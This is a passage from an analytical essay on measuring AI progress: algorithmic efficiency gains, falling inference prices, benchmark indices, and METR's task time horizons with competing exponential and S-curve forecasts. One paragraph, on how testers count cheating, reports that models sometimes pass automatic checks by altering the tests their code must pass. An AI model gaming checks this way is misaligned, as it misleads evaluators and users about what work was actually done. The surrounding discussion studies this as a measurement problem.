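In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000x gain in efficiency. They trained small Transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements gave a gain of less than 2x. Together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older design that reads a text one token after another), they gave 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Published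 estimates for better data, better tokens and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token raise the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their answer is that a few improvements become more valuable as budgets grow. Suppose the reducible loss is proportional to *C*<sup>−*p*</sup> with an old method and to *C*<sup>−*q*</sup> with a new one, where *q* is larger. To match a new model trained with compute *C*, the old method needs an amount proportional to *C*<sup>*q*/*p*</sup>. The new method therefore saves a factor of

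*C*<sup>*q*/*p*</sup> / *C* = *C*<sup>*q*/*p* − 1</sup>

multiplied by a constant. If *p* is 0.08 and *q* is 0.10, the saving grows with the fourth root of compute, so a budget 1,000 times as large makes it 5.6 times as large. With budgets growing 5x a year, measured efficiency would rise 1.5x a year even if nobody invented anything.

In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9x to 29x as the performance target became harder. Extrapolating to a typical large compute budget of 2023, they attribute a 352x efficiency gain to the early Transformer, a further 3.7x to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data, and 2.6x to all other improvements. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic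 scale.

The exact numbers are uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters and a better-tuned LSTM might have done better. Ho and Besiroglu's team had estimated the Transformer's contribution at only 7.2x, though with an interval from 3.3x to 46x. But the pattern fits earlier findings. Hestness and colleagues found that design changes shifted the curve without making it steeper, and Gundlach and colleagues found the same for the post-2017 Transformer changes they tested. Changes that make the curve steeper seem to be rare, and most of the measured progress may come from one of them.

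If so, no single yearly multiplier exists. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models trained with increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency rises about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The multiplier also depends on how much compute the developer uses. At about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency only 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's Law would give.

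### Effective compute

OpenAI compared calculating effective compute to adjusting money for inflation, since an operation in 2019 accomplished more than one in 2012. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute used for the largest training runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain on their image task.

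In a single recent year, a developer's training compute might grow from 1 unit to 5. If efficiency grows 3x, those 5 units are equivalent to 15 of the previous year's units. If it grows 6x, they are equivalent to 30. Under the scaling law, this twofold difference has a much smaller effect on loss. With the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, the reducible loss falls by 34% in the first case and 41% in the second, compared with 22% from compute alone. After five such years, 12% or 7% of the reducible loss would remain, respectively.

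This multiplication treats the two factors as independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects that assumption, citing evidence that past algorithmic gains have favoured large scales. It contrasts the usual formula, which multiplies algorithms by compute to get capability, with an extreme case in which the smaller of the two sets the limit, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose both stand at 10 and algorithms become ten times better. Under the usual formula, capability rises from 100 to 1,000. In the extreme case, it stays at 10 until compute grows. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but in both the extreme case and an intermediate one, a slowdown in compute would also slow the gains from algorithms, and a forecast that lowered only the compute term would be too optimistic.

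Compute also affects how quickly researchers find improvements. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only in large runs looks unremarkable in a small test. Researchers with little compute may therefore discard it. It is unclear how much this matters. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how easily compute and research labour can replace each other range from not at all to fairly easily. More efficient methods also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so algorithmic progress can itself speed up the search for improvements.

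### The price of a fixed capability

Moore's original argument was about the cost of a component. The closest parallel in machine learning is the price a customer pays for a given level of performance. That price depends on the cost of running a model, whereas the estimates in the table are for training.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell. It calculates that cost by multiplying the number of tokens models used on the benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. It halved every 3.6 to 5.2 months, compared with roughly every 17 months for the cost of a transistor.

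Some published figures are much higher. *The Price of Progress* cites a study by Cottier and colleagues in which the price per token for models of equal performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Part of the gap comes from measuring price per token. If that price falls tenfold but a newer model writes eight times as many tokens to reach its answer, the customer saves only 20%. The studies also cover different years, and *The Price of Progress* has many more models per benchmark. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate, 13x a year on average since 2023.

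Even on one benchmark, the rate depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. The headline rate is also based only on models that were good value when they were released. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

Prices can fall without better technology if sellers accept smaller profits. To remove this effect, *Price of Progress* looks at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition keeps prices near cost. After dividing out cheaper hardware, it attributes the remaining decline of about 3x a year to better algorithms. This is close to the 2.7x found for training on text, but the two figures measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence.

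Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models on these tests rose between 3x and 18x a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. At constant cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Customers could get last year's performance for far less money, but those who always wanted the best model paid more each year. Under Moore's Law, old performance also became cheaper, and buyers of new computers also spent part of the gain on better machines.

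Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a fixed workload keeps falling by a conservative 4x a year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The record of running costs is much too short to support such a forecast by itself. The price series in *The Price of Progress* covers 19 months, and Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors needs at least four yearly changes to give any answer.

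### Efficiency and the five tests

Algorithmic efficiency is well defined only for a fixed target, reference method and amount of compute. AlexNet's accuracy is as definite a target as a transistor count, but changing the reference method can turn exponential growth into no growth.

The rate is only roughly stable. Ho and Besiroglu's team found clearly faster progress after the start of 2017 than before, but little difference when they divided the data at other years. If most of the gain comes from rare changes of design, a smooth trend may hide long periods of little progress. Hernandez and Brown cite an older field, mixed-integer programming, which deals with planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. On a fixed set of 1,892 problems and the same hardware, programs for solving them doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. Although the analysis came from the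 head of a company that sells such software, and averaging over so many problems smooths the curve, it still shows that algorithms can improve steadily for decades.

Algorithmic efficiency has almost no record as a forecasting tool. In 2020, OpenAI declined to say whether its trend, a halving of the compute needed every 16 months, would continue. Applied to language models from 2014 to 2023, that rate would have given a gain of about 110x, roughly 200 times smaller than the 22,000x that Ho and Besiroglu's team extrapolated for those years. The two figures come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't refute either of them, but it shows that a rate from one field can't safely be used in another.

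Researchers can explain why many of the improvements behind the trend work, but not why they should arrive at any particular rate. They also don't know how little compute training could need. Mathematicians have proved a minimum number of steps for sorting a list by comparing its items, so programmers know when to stop looking for a fundamentally faster method. Nobody has a comparable minimum for training a network to recognise pictures or write software, and present methods could be close to it or many thousands of times above it.

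## What is measured as progress: benchmarks, indices and task length

Forecasting progress from inputs such as compute, data and better methods requires a measure of what models can do. Moore could count the transistors on a chip, but there is no equivalent unit of ability. Researchers therefore score models on tests, combine many tests into an index, or estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete. These measures give different growth rates, and even differently shaped curves, for the same models.

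### Tests that run out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI system, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning the best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models.

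It is hard to derive a law from these figures. As a percentage, the best score doubled about every three months, and one more doubling would take it to 195%. The odds of success have no ceiling, and they rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, doubling roughly every six weeks. But 97.6% is about 42 problems out of 43, so a single problem can now change the odds greatly. Solving 41 problems gives odds of about 20:1, solving 42 gives 42:1, and solving all 43 gives infinite odds.

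The test also changed. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50-problem version with the corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model can't get credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong, so part of the rise could come from repairs to the test.

Benchmark designers strongly influence how fast scores rise. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, point out that designers often select problems that the best current models fail, so scores on a new test start near zero almost by design. How quickly scores then rise depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty. If all the problems were equally hard, the best score could go from near zero to almost 100% within a few model releases.

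### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling by placing many benchmarks on one scale. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which borrows from the statistics of school exams. Every model has an ability *A*, every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(*A* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the published scores.

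Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 130 and a new one has difficulty 150, both with a steepness of 0.2. A model with ability 130 scores 50% on the old benchmark and 2% on the new one. At 140 the scores are 88% and 12%, and at 150 they are 98% and 50%. By then the old benchmark can barely distinguish stronger models from one another, but the new one can. The program uses the models with informative scores on both to estimate how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty, so Epoch AI can add and drop tests without breaking the series.

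The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between models' abilities are meaningful. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, which means a model at 165 isn't 10% more capable than one at 150.

The best ECI score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the pace rose by about 90% after April 2024, to around 15 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. It later estimated a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index has therefore risen fairly steadily before and after one clear change of pace.

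The faster pace may not extend to every kind of ability. In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an index that Anthropic uses internally has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the index may overstate the real improvement because it too covers tasks that are easy to verify.

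### How METR measures task length

Kwa and West's team at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress in a more familiar unit, human working time. The resulting chart is the closest thing machine learning has to Moore's plot, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* introduces the chart with a comparison to Moore's Law.

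The team began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names, took a person a few seconds. Others included fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), converting data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a financial program run 30 times faster (8 hours). The longest took around 30 hours.

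Next, the team timed professionals who had the relevant expertise but didn't know the particular project. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts. When a task had no usable time, the team estimated one.

Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted the tasks, and a program scored the results. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. In a convenient form, this is

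*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs and *β* the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 0.86, the model completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The last step is to plot the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date and draw a straight line through the best models. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

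The method only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, reports that human time strongly predicted whether models would succeed on METR's tasks. But in a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors mentions a set of paid programming jobs on which a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, had no relation to a model's success. He also warns that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

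*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the main values. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information about METR's November 2026 update.

| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
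| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The recent values are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and too few harder ones remained to show where it would fail.

Better reliability could make the horizon grow exponentially. Suppose a model has the same small chance *q* of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task that takes a human *t* minutes is (1 − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>, and its 50% horizon is about 0.69/*q*. Halving *q* therefore doubles the horizon, and halving it at regular intervals makes the horizon grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning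 and tool use. But the calculation is too simple, because it puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas they found a fifth.

Scaling laws for loss don't explain why the horizon has grown so fast either. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, reducible loss falls by about 22% a year when compute grows 5x a year. If fatal mistakes fell in the same proportion, the horizon would grow by only 28% a year, but it has grown at least threefold a year.

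### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's estimate of the doubling time has changed with the period and the set of tasks. The 2025 paper estimated seven months. METR (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 when it announced Time Horizon 1.1, which used a larger set of tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from that update.

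| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models from 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3x |
| January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 7x |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10x |

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed how much the estimated doubling time depends on the window. He estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Each window is short and contains few leading models, so a single strong release near the end can change the slope noticeably.

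These rates can be checked against GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes in METR's January table. Doubling every 89 days would have raised the horizon to about 48 hours by Astra's release in September 2026, while doubling every seven months would have raised it to only about 13 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the faster rate did much better. This tests the rates on new data, but the test is rather weak because it covers only nine months, the set of tasks changed, and by an earlier METR estimate the horizon of Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere from under 2 hours to over 20.

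The older trend has clearly failed as a forecast. Kwa and colleagues extended it to predict that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach that length in spring 2027.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, all horizons double but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by reworking the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

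An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Most of the longer tasks also have no measured human completion times, according to the later METR note. If the estimates used instead are consistently too high or too low, that bias could account for some of the recent acceleration.

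Measuring longer tasks also takes many more hours of human work. Timing three people on each of ten month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours, twice as many as the entire original study. In May 2026, METR called values above 16 hours unreliable on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the November update relies partly on estimates for its longer tasks.

### Where to set the bar

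A 50% success rate is convenient for statistics because a model's results are most informative on tasks where it succeeds about half the time, but most jobs require a higher one. At an 80% success rate, horizons in the 2025 paper were about five times shorter, but the trend was similar.

Later models don't all fit that pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon set a record and was nearly 11 times as long as the 80% horizon.

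Part of the discrepancy may come from how the curve is fitted. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, *h* and *β*, and the 80% horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. If a model starts to complete a few very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

The method gives no usable answer for work that needs 98% or 99% reliability. With a 50% horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 17 seconds. The METR author doubts that anyone can fit such a figure with current benchmarks. It would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

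Testers face a similar choice about how to count cheating. A model can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the work, for example by changing the tests that its program is supposed to pass. Suppose a model completes 50% of eight-hour tasks honestly and cheats on another 20%. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the horizon is 8 hours. If the tester discards those attempts, the success rate is 50 out of 80, and a curve with the same steepness puts the horizon at about 14 hours. If the checking program misses the cheating and counts those attempts as successes, the horizon is about 21 hours. The highest estimate is more than double the lowest, so a new model that cheats more than the last one could change the trend without being more skilled.

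### How the unit decides the shape

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. Both describe largely the same models. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives a rule of thumb that connects them: about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If *E* is the number of points gained, then

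new horizon = old horizon × 2<sup>*E*/5</sup>

At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, and at the earlier pace of 8 points, every seven and a half months. These are close to METR's recent and older doubling times. They agree partly because the rule comes from models that METR has tested, but the agreement means that linear growth in one measure and exponential growth in the other can be the same progress in different units.

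Computing has had this problem before. In 1999, Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed a "logarithmic law of usefulness":

usefulness = log(technology)

Each doubling of memory or speed adds the same amount of usefulness. If technology doubles every two years, as Moore's Law describes, its usefulness to users therefore grows only linearly. A modern car may contain far more technology than a Model T, but it isn't proportionally better at getting people from one town to another.

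Claasen's law also shows how easily the choice of unit can produce an impressive number. With base-2 logarithms, 128 megabytes of memory has a usefulness of 7, and doubling that usefulness takes 16,384 megabytes. If memory is counted in kilobytes, the same amount has a usefulness of 17, and doubling that usefulness takes nearly 17 million megabytes. "Twice as useful" is therefore meaningless under this law, and only differences in usefulness can be compared.

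Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling AI progress exponential, slowing or sudden requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so the shape of a curve may come from the measure. This makes any claim about the true shape of progress doubtful, including the claim that it is exponential. A forecaster can still use the trend in time horizons to predict next year's time horizon, just as makers of memory chips could use Moore's Law without knowing how much users benefited from more memory.

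In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another measure, the perplexity of its models after pre-training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is the loss on a different scale. The writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. While perplexity was nearly flat, the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Perplexity leaves out post-training, which produced most of OpenAI's gains in those years, and a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the figures. A forecaster who relied on perplexity in 2025 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

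The METR author argues, much as Claasen does about usefulness, that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work a company can automate. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Estimating the value of a longer horizon therefore requires evidence about actual work.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals can change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Kwa and colleagues tried to allow for this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate to the less messy ones. This is some evidence for the trend, but only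 over a narrow range of messiness. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

The subject matter makes an even larger difference. According to the METR author, the same method gives similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. A doubling time measured on software tasks therefore can't be taken as the doubling time for AI in general.

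The November update added tasks that require judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed such tests and wasn't surprised by the results. The results show a weakness but not a rate of progress, because a score of zero doesn't indicate how close a model came. FrontierMath scores were also near zero shortly before they rose.

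Data from inside the companies come closer to real work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) complete research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Counting tasks completed with human help would give higher rates. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026).

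Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

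METR's formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough horizons. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% values are especially uncertain because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. But a large difference between the 50% and 80% results would be expected if agents handle some kinds of work well at any length and fail at others even when the task is short. If they always failed at a quarter of the tasks, they could never reach 80%, however long their horizon was for the rest.

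Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives values 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from the AI Futures Project, is off by a factor of more than 100, although the project had warned that such a gap was possible. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either projection implied. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used his chart to answer a critic who had cited the trends in METR's horizon and the ECI as evidence that very powerful AI was close.

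Much of the gap could come from whose working time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee is far quicker. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Models did about as well as their horizons predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, and worse when it was based on the staff's times. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own researchers would need, dividing Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 by the same 5 to 18 reduces them to about 2 to 8. Naam knows about this difference but puts it at no more than tenfold, and a tenfold correction would leave gaps of 3 to 4.

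The growth of the gap is harder to explain away than its size, and it matters more to whether progress follows a law. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would follow the same curve about 18 months later, at one doubling every 3.6 months. If the gap keeps widening, real work has a slower doubling time, and METR's trend can't be used to predict it.

OpenAI's data can't show which of these two cases is right, because the tasks change from month to month. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)* reports the company's warning that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. If researchers give better models harder tasks, success rates will understate the models' progress. The same report says OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has grown at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which by Naam's rule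 would double the 80% horizon every 3.7 months. To find out whether performance on real work improves as quickly, a company would have to run every new model on the same sample of its research tasks.

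## Exponential, S-curve or faster than exponential

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. This makes it the best candidate for a Moore's Law of machine learning. But several kinds of curve fit its history about equally well, including one that levels off within a few years and one that reaches infinity.

### Why early data fit more than one curve

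Suppose that the best model's horizon starts at 1 minute and doubles at regular intervals. An S-curve can start in almost the same way but have a ceiling of 1,024 minutes, about 17 hours. If *E* is the exponential's value at some date and *K* the ceiling, the S-curve's value is

*E* / (1 + *E*/*K*)

| Doublings | Exponential (minutes) | S-curve (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
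| 9 | 512 | 341 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 683 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 910 |

After seven doublings, the curves are only about 12% apart. METR's estimates have historically had an error of about a factor of two in each direction. The exponential becomes twice as high as the S-curve only when *E* equals *K*, the S-curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Estimates for many models together are more precise than an estimate for one, but an observer can still hardly be sure of a slowdown before it has begun. Three doublings after the inflection point, the curves differ by a factor of nine.

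A ceiling ten times as high would postpone an S-curve's slowdown by 3.3 doublings. The data can therefore rule out low ceilings but can't show that there is no ceiling.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the slowdown might already have started. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had led METR's chart, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues at METR had also tried an S-curve, but had placed the inflection point far in the future.

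A likely reason for the disagreement is that the teams measured error differently. Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error in minutes. If a curve misses a three-hour horizon by 10%, the error is 18 minutes, or 324 when squared. If it gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4, the squared error is only 16. The newest models therefore determine almost all of the curve's shape. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so doubling GPT-4's value counts about 50 times as much as the 10% miss. Logarithms are the better choice because the uncertainty in a horizon is proportional to its length. Their disadvantage is that old models keep their full weight, so a fitted trend is slow to reflect a recent change of pace.

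The paper also has a more elaborate model, in which progress comes from two technologies that multiply each other:

*h* = *c* × *b* × (1 + *d* × *r*)

Here *h* is the horizon, *b* is the quality of the base model, *r* is the quality of its trained reasoning (zero for models without it), and *c* and *d* are constants. When *b* and *r* both follow S-curves, the inflection point for the base model falls on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models appeared, and the one for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026. On this view, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains from larger base models ran out, so the chart continued to look exponential.

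The version with two S-curves had a typical error of about 14 minutes, compared with 54 minutes when *b* and *r* were both exponential and 18 minutes for METR's plain exponential. The version with two exponentials includes a plain exponential as a special case (when *d* is zero), so it could have matched the 18 minutes if Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the horizons, but they fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The errors therefore depend on the method of fitting as well as on the shape, and don't show which shape is right. All three were also calculated on the data used for fitting, and the two-part model has six adjustable constants for 15 AI models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both the mismatch in fitting and the lack of new data.

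They also prove a theorem about stacks of S-curves. Suppose capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, with inflection points at equal intervals. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially. Each technology that levels off then lowers the growth rate by the same amount, so a stack of three grows at rates of about 3, 2 and 1 before it stops. On a logarithmic chart, this curve bends downwards so gradually that a short stretch of it could easily be mistaken for a straight line.

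In the theorem's version, the growth rate can only fall. In METR's data it has risen, with a doubling time of about seven months before 2024 and about half that since. The two-part model can allow for a temporary acceleration, because its reasoning component starts from zero in 2024. A longer one would require another new technology. Ge and colleagues state that their forecast assumes no further breakthrough, but unless someone can identify breakthroughs in advance, a defender of the model could explain any later growth by adding another S-curve. Kurzweil's account of successive computing technologies has the same weakness.

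### How the forecasts turned out

The paper does not give the ceiling of its single S-curve, but such a curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. That date falls between the releases of OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. METR originally estimated about an hour and a half for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the curve should have been at about 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. Even if the curve had already reached 3 hours, GPT-5's value on METR's newer tasks, the ceiling would be only 6 hours.

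Claude Opus 4.5 came out just after the last model in the fit, so its result on the original tasks is a test of the curve. METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. That is above the ceiling, but the confidence interval starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result alone doesn't refute the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval that starts at 5 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September.

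METR had changed its set of tasks by then, but that can't explain why Astra's horizon is 12 times the ceiling. METR reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, and Opus 4.5's estimate rose by only about 10%.

The exponential forecast should be tested the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes in February 2025, and Kwa and colleagues' main estimate was that the horizon doubles every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of their paper, also gives a doubling time of 143 days based on 2024 models. It reports about 70 days when the same method is applied to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

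| Forecast from 1 hour in February 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | at most 3.3 hours | at most 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Doubling every 143 days | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| Doubling every 70 days | 31 hours | 250 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of about four after one year and more than six after a year and a half. In early 2026 it was no better than the S-curve. The exponential form still held, since the horizon kept growing by large factors and the S-curve's ceiling did not appear, but the rate was wrong, and a forecaster needs both. A forecast using the fastest rate would have been too high by a factor of six.

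Ge and colleagues' more cautious claim, that the exponential forecasts were fragile, holds up better than their curve. Their two-part model gave nearly the same projections as METR's old trend until July 2026. Measured values were well above both before that date, so the error they shared mattered more than the dispute over which one was right.

### What the data can and cannot separate

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used one statistical model to estimate every AI system's ability and every task's difficulty together. He compared four shapes for ability over time: a straight line (which makes the horizon exponential), a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. All four fitted METR's recent data about equally well, but their average predicted dates for reaching two very long horizons are far apart.

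| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
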